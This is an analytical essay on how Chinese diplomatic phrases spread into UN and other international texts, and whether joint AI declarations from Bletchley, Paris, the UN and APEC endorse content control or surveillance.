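The process usually starts when a Chinese leader uses a phrase in a speech. Diplomats then put it into joint communiqués with friendly governments and propose it for a UN text. Once one resolution contains the phrase, they can ask for it in later texts as agreed language. Chinese state media report each new appearance as a sign that the world approves.

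President Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" at home in 2007, according to *China's influence at the United Nations* (Garcia-Herrero, Storella and Weil, 2024). Xi Jinping made it the umbrella term for his foreign policy and used it at the UN in 2015. By 2017 it appeared more often than "Belt and Road", the name of China's global infrastructure program, in an online collection of Xi's important speeches, according to the research site Echowall.

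The phrase sounds harmless, but its vagueness is part of the problem. *Mixed report card*, a 2022 study from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the concept as deliberately nebulous. Courtney Fung and Shing-hon Lam, who wrote the study, interpret it as a claim that each country follows its own path and may choose the values that suit it, so that human rights are no longer universal. A delegate who agrees that humanity shares a future has not necessarily agreed to any of that.

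Chinese diplomats got the phrase, or something close to it, into several UN texts within a year. CGTN proudly lists them in *UN echoes China's concept in resolutions preventing outer space arms race*. A resolution of February 10, 2017, on Africa's development called for a "shared future". On March 17 the Security Council used the full phrase in resolution 2344, on Afghanistan, and six days later the Human Rights Council used it in two more resolutions. That autumn it appeared in two draft resolutions on weapons in space in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Diplomat (2017) noted that hardly any foreign media noticed the last of these, while Beijing saw it as a big victory for its diplomacy and for Xi himself.

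The order of the steps varies. Xi was still adding the phrase to bilateral statements long after the UN had used it, including one with Vietnam in December 2023. Garcia-Herrero and her co-authors also find that China has become less patient. It used to promote an idea at home for years before taking it to the UN, but in 2021 Xi announced the Global Development Initiative at the General Assembly.

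In March 2018 China sponsored a whole resolution, not just a phrase, at the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights. *Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights* (2018) passed by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against. Britain, Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea abstained, and no European country voted in favor. The 28 included democracies such as Brazil, Chile, Mexico and South Africa.

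The phrase appears only in the last paragraph of the preamble, altered to a shared future "for human beings in which human rights are enjoyed by all". Earlier paragraphs affirm that human rights are universal and indivisible. The text is therefore poor evidence that the Council accepted Beijing's theory of human rights.

The operative paragraphs, which set out what states should do, are more worrying than the slogan. They call for dialogue, and for technical assistance at the request of the government concerned and according to its priorities, but do not mention investigating abuses. In the resolution, the Council also asked its advisory committee to study how such assistance could promote cooperation, which gave China a reason to raise the subject again.

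China brought a new draft to the Council in 2020, and by then other governments were paying attention. *Vote on 'mutually beneficial cooperation' resolution highlights divisive nature of Chinese initiative*, by the Geneva human rights group ISHR, describes states clashing over the draft and insisting on a vote. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 16, with 8 abstentions. The only opponent of the earlier resolution, the United States, had since left the Council, so all 16 votes against came from other countries.

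### How governments got Chinese wording out again

Even agreed language can be reversed. The best-documented case involves the UN's political mission in Afghanistan, whose mandate the Security Council must renew regularly.

The renewals of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all welcomed regional trade and transit efforts such as the Belt and Road Initiative. In March 2019 the United States and some other members said they could no longer accept this wording. China refused to drop it, so the Council extended the mission for only six months with a bare technical text.

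The dispute returned that September. Germany and Indonesia, which were drafting the resolution, tried to avoid it by referring generally to "regional connectivity, trade and transit" and leaving out the "shared future" phrase, which the 2017 and 2018 renewals had contained. Security Council Report's *Afghanistan* (2019), from an organization that follows the Council's negotiations, describes four rounds of talks in two weeks. China called the draft unbalanced, threatened to block it, and finally circulated a short rival text with Russia's support.

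The night before the mandate expired, the members reached a compromise that did not mention the Belt and Road, and they adopted it unanimously on September 17. According to Dawn's *UN Council overcomes Chinese veto threat to renew Afghan mission* (2019), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, regretted that a few countries had refused to keep text on which everyone had previously agreed. His complaint shows that Beijing had hoped three years of repeating the text would secure its place in the resolutions.

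Removing the words left a much weaker resolution, though. iNFOnews' *UN adopts Afghan resolution without China's 'Belt and Road'* reports that negotiators cut the draft from six and a half pages to two and a half, dropping passages on the Afghan security forces, Islamic State fighters and the growing number of displaced people. According to the United Nations (2019) account of the meeting, Britain's ambassador complained that one member's "extraneous issues" had prevented a stronger text. The mission kept its mandate, but negotiators would have given up much less by keeping the slogan out in 2016.

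Vigilance about China's wording can also go too far. In June 2020 Britain objected to the phrase "our shared vision for a common future" in a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, on behalf of itself, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. UNA-UK's *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*, from a British charity that supports the UN, pointed out that similar wording had been common at the UN since at least 1987 and that British ministers used it too. It also argued that there is nothing wrong with a phrase having national origins, since "We the peoples" in the UN Charter comes from the US constitution.

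The president of the General Assembly settled the argument by replacing the Chinese phrase with "the common future of present and coming generations", according to The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text*. The new wording seems unlikely to protect anyone's rights better than the original. India's motives were at least consistent, since its officials told The Wire that they had opposed the Chinese phrase in other forums for some time.

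Meanwhile, the First Committee kept using the phrase, even after France, Britain and the United States jointly objected in November 2021 that it had no connection with preventing an arms race in space. A year later, Xinhua's *UN General Assembly First Committee includes "community of shared future for humankind"* (2022) celebrated three more resolutions containing the phrase and a sixth consecutive year of success. In *Envoy stresses China's concept of shared future for humanity*, Zhang (2022) reported that a senior Chinese diplomat called attempts to block the phrase "political manipulation".

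The voting rules probably explain most of the difference. The First Committee and the Human Rights Council decide by majority, so China needed only enough votes. In the Security Council the United States had a veto, and the anniversary declaration could be adopted only if nobody objected, so a few determined governments could force a change. The two General Assembly resolutions on AI passed by consensus, which gave democracies more control over the wording than they have in a First Committee vote but also makes it harder for them to say later that they disagreed with it.

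### How far the phrase has spread

Researchers have counted Chinese phrases in UN documents, with less dramatic results than either Beijing or its critics might expect.

The Lowy Institute counted General Assembly resolutions that used "win-win cooperation", "community of shared future", or "shared future" on its own. Its yearly figures add up to 6 mentions in 2015, 12 in 2017, 11 in 2019 and 7 in 2021. The Assembly adopts roughly 300 resolutions a year, so the phrases were rare even at their peak. The institute attributes the decline after 2017 to coordinated resistance by the United States and others.

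That explanation is plausible, but the numbers are too small to prove it. A single resolution can contain two of the phrases. Plain "shared future" also appears in one to three resolutions in almost every year from 2000, well before China promoted it, so some of the later mentions probably have nothing to do with Beijing. The 2022 figure of 3 covers only the months to September, so it omits the First Committee's three resolutions that November.

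Garcia-Herrero and her co-authors, writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, searched a much wider set of documents, including reports and meeting records, for mentions of five Chinese initiatives and six Western ones. The Belt and Road Initiative came up far more than any other, with over 500 mentions in 2019 alone, though its count has since fallen. "Shared future for mankind" was among the least cited of the Chinese initiatives. The Global Compact for Migration, which Germany promoted, was cited more often than every Chinese initiative except the Belt and Road.

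However, the count includes criticism as well as endorsement. An American speech attacking the Belt and Road adds to it just as a Pakistani speech praising it does, and the researchers could not tell the two apart. They also looked at which countries the documents named near each initiative, and for the Chinese initiatives it was overwhelmingly China. If the phrases had caught on, one would expect other countries to feature more prominently.

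The strongest statistical evidence for Chinese influence comes from *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations*, a conference paper by Lam and Fung (2021) that compared the annual reports of 54 UN departments and agencies with Chinese official documents. Bodies whose leaders came from China, or from states that vote like China, used more terms of Chinese origin. They also tended to use ordinary words such as "cooperation" in senses closer to the Chinese government's.

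This correlation could have another explanation. China seeks leadership posts in agencies concerned with development, and those agencies would have reasons to write about Chinese infrastructure whoever led them. But if Lam and Fung are right, appointments may spread China's vocabulary more than signatures on declarations do, because an agency head influences every report the agency writes.

### China's AI proposals since 2023

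China has followed a similar sequence on AI, but faster. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The initiative asks countries and companies to respect other states' sovereignty and to obey local law wherever they provide AI. For a chatbot in China, local law includes the ban on undermining national unity.

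China's delegate at Bletchley, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, then used his speech to promote the wider program, offering to work with others on Xi's development, security and civilization initiatives and on "a global community of shared future". The Bletchley Declaration contains none of these slogans.

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Two months later China published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, and the passage Wang quotes presents the plan as a way to implement the resolution. The support of democracies thus became useful to Beijing, which could claim a mandate for its own program from a text that the United States had backed. The program is about training and access to technology, though. The claim would be far more troubling if the plan had cited the resolution in support of content rules.

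China repeated its main ideas in groups where it has more influence. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, called digital sovereignty and the right to development central to AI governance. The same month China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points favor a UN-centered system based on national sovereignty. Wang observes that the plan calls for governments to protect privacy but never mentions freedom of expression or access to information.

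Naderi (2023), in *Bletchley Declaration*, quotes Wu telling the Bletchley summit that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group led by China and Russia, declared nearly the same thing. Beijing can use this principle to attack American export controls on AI chips. The principle has little to do with censorship, and many governments that worry about depending on foreign technology would agree with it anyway.

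Beijing's latest step is the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that no major Western democracy joined. WAICO is independent of the UN but invokes the principles of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the event. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

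WAICO was still mostly a signed agreement after the summer. Graylin, a technologist who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, listed its first substantial work program among the things to watch for in the autumn. He thinks China intends to set standards and make poorer countries dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. But he also thinks WAICO would complement the UN's work in practice, by providing much the same training and computing power as a fund that Guterres has proposed. He therefore favors taking part as observers over a boycott.

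His colleague Paul Triolo reports that after Xi's speech at the same conference, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Xi had said that AI must always remain under human control, language Western scientists had been using for years. Chinese leaders adopt foreign vocabulary too, which complicates the account of Chinese terms spreading abroad.

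### How state media reported Bletchley and Paris

If Beijing uses joint AI texts to justify its domestic rules, its own media are an obvious place to look for evidence. The examples from Bletchley and Paris are mixed.

Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) is the closest example. Experts it cited said that "China's experience in AI governance can be an example" for other countries, particularly developing ones. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar at a university in Nanjing, contrasted the EU's approach of regulating in advance with China's, which he said lets companies launch products first and regulates when necessary. That description may not fit developers who have to wait for officials to test their chatbots before launch.

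The article did connect Bletchley with China's domestic AI governance, but the rule it named was a new requirement for ethics review committees in sensitive research. It did not mention core socialist values, refusal tests or the Interim Measures. Much of the article was about Western hypocrisy in inviting China to some sessions and excluding it from others.

In an opinion piece on CGTN's website, the London-based journalist Bobby Naderi suggested that cooperation after Bletchley could balance EU ideals on privacy and surveillance with the interests of China and the United States. That would turn a safety declaration into an argument for compromise on surveillance, which is what critics worry about. But the suggestion was one sentence by an outside contributor, and CGTN attached a note that the views were his own.

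CGTN's report on Paris did not connect the statement with Chinese AI rules. It quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who said that China takes AI safety seriously, supports open-source AI and opposes "ideological divisions". From JD Vance's speech, it included only his fear that "certain content moderation efforts" might lead to authoritarian censorship, and left out his warning about partnering with authoritarian regimes.

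These few articles were written in English for foreigners, so they show how Beijing wants the outside world to see the summits but are weak evidence of what people in China read about them. Still, an outlet that wanted to claim foreign approval for content control had two good opportunities here and used neither. The editors may have judged that foreign readers would find the claim absurd, or that mentioning censorship would spoil a favorable story.

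### Did policy follow the words?

UN General Assembly votes are a rough test of whether China's vocabulary influences other governments. If it did, their votes should have moved closer to China's as the phrases spread.

The Lowy Institute examined UN votes from 2000 to 2020 and found that the average positions of low- and middle-income countries hardly changed. China moved toward them after 2015, so their votes became more similar because Beijing adapted to the majority. On human rights resolutions, the share of votes that other countries cast the same way as China was also fairly flat from 2010 to 2021. Garcia-Herrero and colleagues studied roll-call votes since 1971 and also found that agreement with China was very stable, which surprised them given the country's economic growth.

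The test is limited because many poorer countries already voted with China most of the time and had little room to move closer. It also doesn't measure domestic policy. A country could copy China's internet rules without changing how it votes at the UN.

Weapons in space are a clearer case of China's language being adopted without practical effect. China and Russia proposed a treaty on them in 2008 and revised it in 2014. From 2017 the First Committee repeatedly put Xi's phrase into its resolutions on the same topic. Yet the treaty has found few supporters, even among countries that want binding rules for space, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026). At the Glasgow climate talks, delegates likewise discussed "ecological civilization" while China's coal consumption was surging, so the slogan did not describe even China's own policy.

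China has also sought foreign endorsements on human rights, some of them far more explicit than any AI declaration. The Human Rights Council adopted China's resolutions on cooperation in 2018 and 2020. In July 2019, China persuaded a group of states to sign a letter claiming that it respects and protects human rights in its counterterrorism work in Xinjiang. The UN human rights office still concluded in 2022 that China's conduct there might amount to crimes against humanity. But when Western governments asked the Council to debate that report, they lost by 19 votes to 17.

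That vote was a success for Beijing. The phrase "shared future" probably had little to do with it, since China could also offer loans, trade and support on other votes. Still, a government that signed the Xinjiang letter would have found it awkward to vote for the debate, because the letter explicitly approves of a specific repressive policy. A government that endorses "safe" AI at a summit can later criticize Chinese censorship without that awkwardness.

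Chinese phrases also seem to have more influence when funding is attached to them. In 2015 Xi pledged $1 billion for a UN peace and development fund, and Chinese officials dominate its steering committee. Since 2018, more than a third of the projects approved in the development half of the fund have had "Belt and Road" in their titles. Officials who want these grants have a good reason to use the vocabulary, whether or not they agree with it.

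Perhaps foreign endorsements matter mainly within China. The Diplomat's account of 2017 suggests that Beijing counted a UN citation as a victory because it raised Xi's standing at home, whether or not any foreign ministry changed its policy. This kind of influence would not show up in UN votes, and it would be easy to obtain, since a sentence in a preamble is enough.

The best evidence on AI will probably come from WAICO's training courses. If officials return from Shanghai and write registration rules, keyword lists and refusal quotas into their own countries' laws, China will have exported its policy as well as its wording. Even then, the courses would be a more likely cause than the signatures at Bletchley or Paris, because none of the major Western democracies that signed those texts has joined WAICO.

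## Do the AI texts signed so far endorse content control or surveillance?

The Bletchley Declaration, the two UN resolutions of 2024, the France-China statement, the Paris statement and the AI passages of APEC's Shenzhen Outlook do not mention core socialist values or endorse content control or police surveillance. The New Delhi Declaration is very unlikely to be an exception. It is about access to AI and its economic benefits, and the Trump administration endorsed it a year after Vance attacked authoritarian censorship in Paris.

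Leaving out the twelve values is an easy test to pass, though, because Beijing doesn't ask foreign governments to endorse them. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative appeals to values he attributes to all humanity, including democracy and freedom. Even the BRICS leaders' AI statement of July 2025, which no Western state joined, omits the Party's list. So a text could be quite useful to Beijing without containing any Party ideology.

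It is more informative to ask what a Chinese official could quote from each text without misquoting it, and what a critic of censorship could quote back. For that purpose the clauses fall into four classes:

- Endorsements approve of content control or surveillance, or commit governments to it.
- Citable wording approves of neither, but a censor could quote it accurately in defense of one. Respect for each country's laws is the usual example.
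- Neutral wording has no real bearing on speech or surveillance.
- Protective wording counts against control, usually by invoking human rights.

China has received endorsements of its politics in other documents, such as the 2019 letter on Xinjiang. Wang quotes another from the China-Africa action plan for 2025–2027, which she lists among Beijing's AI policy documents. In it, African governments offer "firm support to China on issues relating to its core interests", and Chinese officials count Xinjiang among those interests. The Bletchley and Paris texts contain no comparable endorsement.

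### Human rights at Bletchley

Human rights appear in three sentences of the declaration that the UK government published, but none of those sentences is a promise by a government to respect them. In the first, the signatories welcome international cooperation on AI that aims, among other things, to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms. In the second, they hope that AI in public services will help people enjoy their human rights. In the third, they welcome the recognition that a dozen concerns, including human rights, fairness, human oversight and privacy, need attention, and they call this work urgent.

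Amnesty International noticed this in the week of the summit. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab welcomed the references to rights but feared they were "mere lip service" because the declaration does not refer to governments' existing obligations under international human rights law.

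They are right about the wording. The declaration contains neither the phrase "human rights law" nor "freedom of expression". A reference to existing law would have pointed to duties that governments already have, whereas "needs to be addressed" leaves open who should do what.

But Amnesty's staff blamed the weakness on an agenda influenced by the AI industry, a preoccupation with future catastrophes, and a guest list with no human rights groups. They did not blame China, which they mentioned only as one of the signatories. They also accused the UK and the US of trying to weaken the Council of Europe's AI treaty by excluding private companies and adding loopholes for national security. If they were right, some of the democracies at Bletchley had their own reasons to avoid firm language on rights.

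There is some evidence that who attended the summit also affected the wording. Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 governments published principles asking companies that develop advanced AI to respect the rule of law, human rights, due process and democracy. All seven governments then attended the summit, where the declaration mentioned neither democracy nor the rule of law. China's participation is an obvious possible explanation, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also joined the declaration, and there was less reason to mention democracy in a document about catastrophic risk.

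The declaration also contains little about governments' own use of AI. The signatories assign a "particularly strong responsibility" to developers of the most capable systems, and they want more transparency from private companies. Their closest reference to policing is the word "justice", in a list of areas of daily life where organizations already use AI and where it poses risks. China's chatbot rules do not cover police systems either.

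Two parts of the Bletchley Declaration could help a censor. In one, the signatories express concern about "deceptive content" and disinformation. Democracies share that concern, but China bans "false and harmful" information alongside political dissent, and the signatories did not define disinformation. In the other, they recognize that countries may classify and manage risks according to their own circumstances and laws.

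On the other side, the declaration does not contain the word "sovereignty" or refer to cultural diversity. The signatories also limited their plans for joint work to "AI safety risks of shared concern". That phrase covers pathogens, but not chatbots that answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, because those worry only China among the governments present.

### Stronger promises in New York and Paris

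China co-sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, from March 2024, which suggests that a text need not be weak on rights to get China's signature. In the resolution, the General Assembly calls on states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It also affirms that people have the same rights online as offline. Amnesty had found this kind of reference to existing law lacking four months earlier.

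The resolution covers AI outside the military, so it applies to police software. Read literally, it calls on China to stop using the platform that flagged people in Xinjiang for using too much electricity. Beijing would no doubt reply that the platform complies with human rights law, and the resolution gives nobody the authority to decide whether it does. The Australian institute's report on minority-language surveillance came out 20 months after the vote, so the promise doesn't seem to have restrained such surveillance.

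Still, a democracy can apparently ask for much more than it got at Bletchley without losing China's support. But Wang notes that at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China refused to endorse a blueprint for ethical, human-centric military AI that dozens of countries backed. At the next summit, in Spain in early 2026, both China and the United States stayed out of the joint declaration. She sees this as a sign that Beijing is reluctant to endorse commitments that others draft outside its preferred forums. The UN is one of those forums, which may explain why China accepted the stronger language there.

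The American resolution also contains wording that China could cite. It allows for national priorities and circumstances, and it encourages watermarks and labels that help people recognize manipulated content. China could present the labels it has required since September 2025, including the metadata that helps officials trace a video to its source, as an example of what the resolution encourages.

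China's own resolution of July 2024 offers less evidence on this question. Its best-known clause calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The clause is probably aimed at American restrictions on chip exports, and it does not affect what a chatbot may tell its users.

In Paris, the signatories supported making AI "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and they mentioned human rights law elsewhere in the statement. But they also promised to keep working on AI's risks to "information integrity", a term researchers use for the reliability of what the public reads and hears. A Chinese regulator could easily use the same term for deleting "rumors", a label officials often apply to true reports that embarrass them.

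The BRICS statement is a useful comparison because no Western government had a say in it. Wang quotes the BRICS leaders as calling "digital sovereignty and the right to development" the key to global AI governance. Digital sovereignty usually means a state's authority over the data, networks and online services in its territory, so a government could cite something close to its usual meaning to justify filtering chatbots. The leaders also ask for respect for linguistic, cultural and ethnic diversity and for less discrimination in AI systems. The BRICS text, like the Western ones, contains both protective wording and wording that a government could cite to justify censorship. It differs mainly by starting from the state's authority, whereas the Bletchley signatories only acknowledged that national approaches vary.

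### "Safe" in New York, "secure" in Chengdu

Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a text can shift in meaning between its English and Chinese versions. The translation of the American resolution limits this problem. The English title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the official Chinese title uses *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure". Neither version of the resolution mentions political security, and the words around *anquan* suggest a technical meaning.

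A July 2026 statement from an APEC forum on AI, which China hosted in Chengdu, is more ambiguous (APEC, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which decides which chatbots may launch, published the statement on its website in Chinese and English. The word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, appears five times in the Chinese text, and the English version translates it as "secure" or "security" each time.

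The members encourage, for instance, "AI development that prioritizes security". An American official reading this probably thinks of hackers and stolen data. In Chinese the phrase is closer to "AI development that puts *anquan* first", which can be read to include political security, though the English version doesn't suggest this. Chinese officials regard political security as the fundamental task of national security.

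The clause on open-source models matters more in practice. In APEC's English version, members support open-source projects that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". A Chinese company must pass an *anquan* assessment, which includes the refusal tests, before it offers a chatbot to the public. A Chinese regulator could therefore quote the clause accurately and describe those tests as the strong *anquan* assurance that 21 economies recommend, though this would surprise most of the other members.

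The British and US governments helped create this ambiguity by removing "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. "Security" suits their current priorities better. Chinese drafters don't have to change their wording, because *anquan* has always meant both safety and security.

Apart from its security wording, the Chengdu statement is mostly about trade, skills and infrastructure. It mentions data protection but not privacy, human rights or freedom of expression. Its nearest equivalent to "national circumstances" is a reference to members' "diverse needs".

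### What the Shenzhen Outlook has on AI

The press reports that found little about AI in the APEC leaders' text of November 2026 were broadly right. The innovation chapter of the Chinese version, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), mentions AI twice. The leaders commend APEC's efforts to advance discussion, including its AI initiative for 2026–2030, and encourage members to address the deliberate misuse of AI. The initiative, which APEC leaders had already adopted, opens with AI's promise for innovation, productivity and prosperity.

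The leaders also promise in this chapter to cooperate on data protection and privacy. The chapter does not mention human rights, free expression or sovereignty. In another chapter, the leaders insisted on national discretion over energy, letting each economy choose its energy mix according to its own priorities, but they attached no such clause to their passage on digital technology.

The leaders support innovation that is *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "centered on the people", which might make a Chinese reader think of the Party because Xi has used the slogan for his development policy since 2015. The usual Western term, "human-centric", refers to human beings as individuals, whereas *renmin* is the collective "people" of the People's Republic. This is hardly an endorsement of anything, since every government claims to serve its people, but it shows that a Party slogan can appear in an international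 text without looking like one.

APEC members argued about individual words until late in the talks. 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers what Taiwan's delegation disclosed the night before the leaders adopted the text. China had hoped for consensus by the evening of November 17 but had not reached it. The main disputes were over concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI", short for Trump's "Super Intelligence". The delegation warned against treating this as simply a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, and added that APEC may negotiate to the last minute in any year. ABC Color notes that the leaders failed to issue a joint communiqué in 2018.

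The dispute may have affected the wording of the clause on misuse. The Chinese text refers to "AI and other emerging technologies", as does the Russian text on the Kremlin's website, which 72news quotes in *Лидеры АТЭС договорились бороться с утечками данных и мошенничеством в Сети* (2026). But the English sentence in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* refers to "digital and emerging technologies" and does not name AI.

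TASS, a Russian state news agency, might have translated the sentence loosely. However, the Chinese text repeatedly uses its equivalent of "digital and emerging technologies" in the same chapter, so the Chinese drafters could have used it here too. APEC's digital and AI ministers also had a sentence on this subject, and its English version refers to "AI and other emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026). Perhaps the leaders' negotiators borrowed the ministers' sentence and later removed "AI" from the English, while the Chinese and Russian versions kept the older wording.

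Another difference matters more for censorship. In English and Chinese, the leaders worry about misuse of AI for "malicious" ends, but the Russian version uses *protivopravnykh*, "unlawful". Under that wording, misuse depends on what the local government has banned rather than on what the user intends. Russian law punishes people for discrediting the army, so a clause about fraud could also cover someone who asks a chatbot to draft an antiwar leaflet. The practical risk is small because APEC works in English and the Outlook binds nobody, but a Russian official who quotes the Kremlin's version will be quoting something broader than his American counterpart approved.

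In at least one prominent summary, Chinese media did not emphasize the AI passage to the home audience. *（深圳APEC）2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望发布* (卢, 2026), a report from the state agency China News Service, covered the Outlook's passages on trade, digital infrastructure, skills and energy but did not mention AI.

### How the texts compare

None of the clauses below endorses content control or surveillance. Most of the texts contain several kinds of wording, so the table gives the clause from each that seems most directly relevant to the dispute, or the best-known clause if none is directly relevant.

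| Text | Quotation | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Citable | Leaves each state to classify risks under its own laws |
| UN resolution 78/265, 2024 | "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online" | Protective | Applies existing rights to AI |
| France-China, 2024 | "respect linguistic plurality and cultural diversity" | Protective | Conflicts with China's treatment of minority languages |
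| UN resolution 78/311, 2024 | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | Neutral | Concerns trade and access to technology |
| Paris, 2025 | "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Protective | Makes human rights a basis for AI |
| BRICS, 2025 (no Western state) | "Digital sovereignty and the right to development" | Citable | Starts from the state's authority |
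| APEC forum in Chengdu, 2026 | "AI development that prioritizes security" | Citable | *Anquan* can include political security |
| Shenzhen Outlook, 2026 | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" | Neutral | Appears beside data breaches and online scams |

Two of these decisions could reasonably go the other way.

The Bletchley clause about national circumstances and legal frameworks looks neutral given why the drafters probably wanted it. In November 2023 the EU was negotiating a law that sorts AI systems by risk, while the United States was relying on an executive order that President Biden had signed two days before the summit. Neither wanted a declaration that implied the other's approach was right, so the clause suited both of them.

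The Bletchley clause on risk classification also suited China, whose standards committee put violations of core socialist values at the top of its own classification four months later. Whatever the signatories intended, a Chinese official could truthfully tell another government that they recognized that countries might classify AI risks under their own laws. But the clause does not endorse China's classification, because the signatories wrote only that such classifications "could" be part of a country's approach "where appropriate", and they did not approve any particular one.

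It is less clear whether the France-China clause on diversity endorses content control or surveillance. Wang treats it as a principle that Beijing violates. China uses algorithms to police minority communities, and in March 2026 its legislature was considering a law on "ethnic unity" that, she writes, seeks to erase minority language rights. On this reading, a Tibetan who wants schooling or search results in Tibetan can cite the statement against the government that signed it.

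A censor could read the same words differently. Beijing often argues that each civilization has its own values and that outsiders shouldn't impose theirs. On that reading of cultural diversity, a chatbot that repeats the Party's view of history is just reflecting Chinese culture, and foreign complaints about it are disrespectful. France, by contrast, has long promoted cultural diversity to protect French-language films and music from English-language competition.

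The rest of the sentence makes the protective reading the stronger one. The two governments hold that AI "must provide inclusive access for all" and make content available in ways that respect diversity. A refusal to answer makes content unavailable, so a censor citing the sentence would have to quote only its last few words. If the statement had mentioned "cultural diversity" without the language about access, "citable" would have been the better label.

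### When leaving something out is a cost

Wang complains that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan covers privacy but not free expression. The same complaint applies to the Bletchley Declaration, which lists privacy among its dozen concerns but covers free expression only by implication, through the phrase "fundamental freedoms." The Shenzhen chapter on innovation also covers privacy but not free expression.

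Privacy probably appears in these texts because China already has rules against companies abusing personal data, and its chatbot regulations include a privacy clause. These rules restrain companies much more than they restrain the police. A promise of free expression would be more awkward for China because it would directly contradict the refusal tests.

Leaving censorship out of a declaration is more likely to do harm if the declaration covers many other issues. Nobody expects a text on a single danger, such as nuclear launch decisions, to cover censorship. But if a text lists transparency, fairness, accountability, ethics and bias and doesn't mention speech, readers might conclude that the omission was deliberate and that the signatories don't count censorship among the problems of AI.

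The silence in Shenzhen is unremarkable because APEC deals with trade and its members rarely discuss human rights there. The Chengdu forum, also part of APEC, is a more serious case because it dealt only with AI, its members listed what they value in AI policy, and the regulator that polices chatbots published the list.

Omissions are still less useful to a censor than citable wording, because they can't be quoted. But they leave people who oppose censorship with less to cite. A Vietnamese blogger who objects to a keyword filter can quote the UN resolution to her government, which joined the consensus on it. Vietnam also belongs to APEC, but the Chengdu statement contains nothing on free expression that she could quote.

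## Has anyone measured whether such endorsements confer legitimacy?

No published study appears to test whether a joint AI declaration makes China's AI rules more acceptable to anyone. Political scientists have measured the effects of foreign criticism, state visits, propaganda broadcasts and human rights treaties, and some of these seem to help authoritarian governments. But the biggest effect comes from a broadcast, which hardly resembles a non-binding text on AI. And a ruler who stays in power longer after a visit or a treaty may have discouraged opponents without winning anyone over.

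*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the closest study on AI itself, is a survey experiment on regulation. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In its conjoint design, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The gaps on the other two features were about 3 points.

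None of the features listed the countries behind a proposal, so the experiment cannot show what a British or Chinese signature adds. But if people barely care whether AI rules are national or international, they may not care much who signed them either.

The Chinese results also suggest that a foreign signature could add only limited legitimacy. Support for regulating AI in China was already among the highest of the countries surveyed, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international. But the questions were about regulation in general, and someone who wants the state to regulate AI may still dislike a chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

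### Citizens of authoritarian states

Most experiments on this audience test the effect of criticism rather than praise. For *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 internet users in China in February 2016. A control group read nothing. The rest read a short news item in which a spokeswoman for the United States or the African Union (half each) criticized women's rights in China and told the government to improve them. All respondents then said whether women's rights in China were good enough and whether they would sign a petition to improve them.

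The American criticism backfired, reducing complaints about women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign the petition by about 7.7. The same words from the African Union had no measurable effect. Gruffydd-Jones thinks respondents were defending their country against a rival, and two other results support this explanation. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride, and it vanished when the spokeswoman added that she blamed the government and not the Chinese people.

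His results don't show that American approval has the opposite effect. Earlier psychological experiments that he cites found that people are especially defensive when outsiders criticize their group, but no more likely to believe praise from their own group than praise from outsiders. Signing an AI text is closer to praise, or at least to polite agreement, so the mechanism he found may not operate.

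The result matters more for the alternatives to signing, because a democracy that stays out of a declaration and publicly condemns Chinese censorship might also strengthen the Party's support at home. Refusing to sign therefore isn't automatically the safer choice. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only women's rights. Researchers in China can't run surveys on more sensitive subjects, and people may react differently to criticism of something they personally resent, such as losing a social media account.

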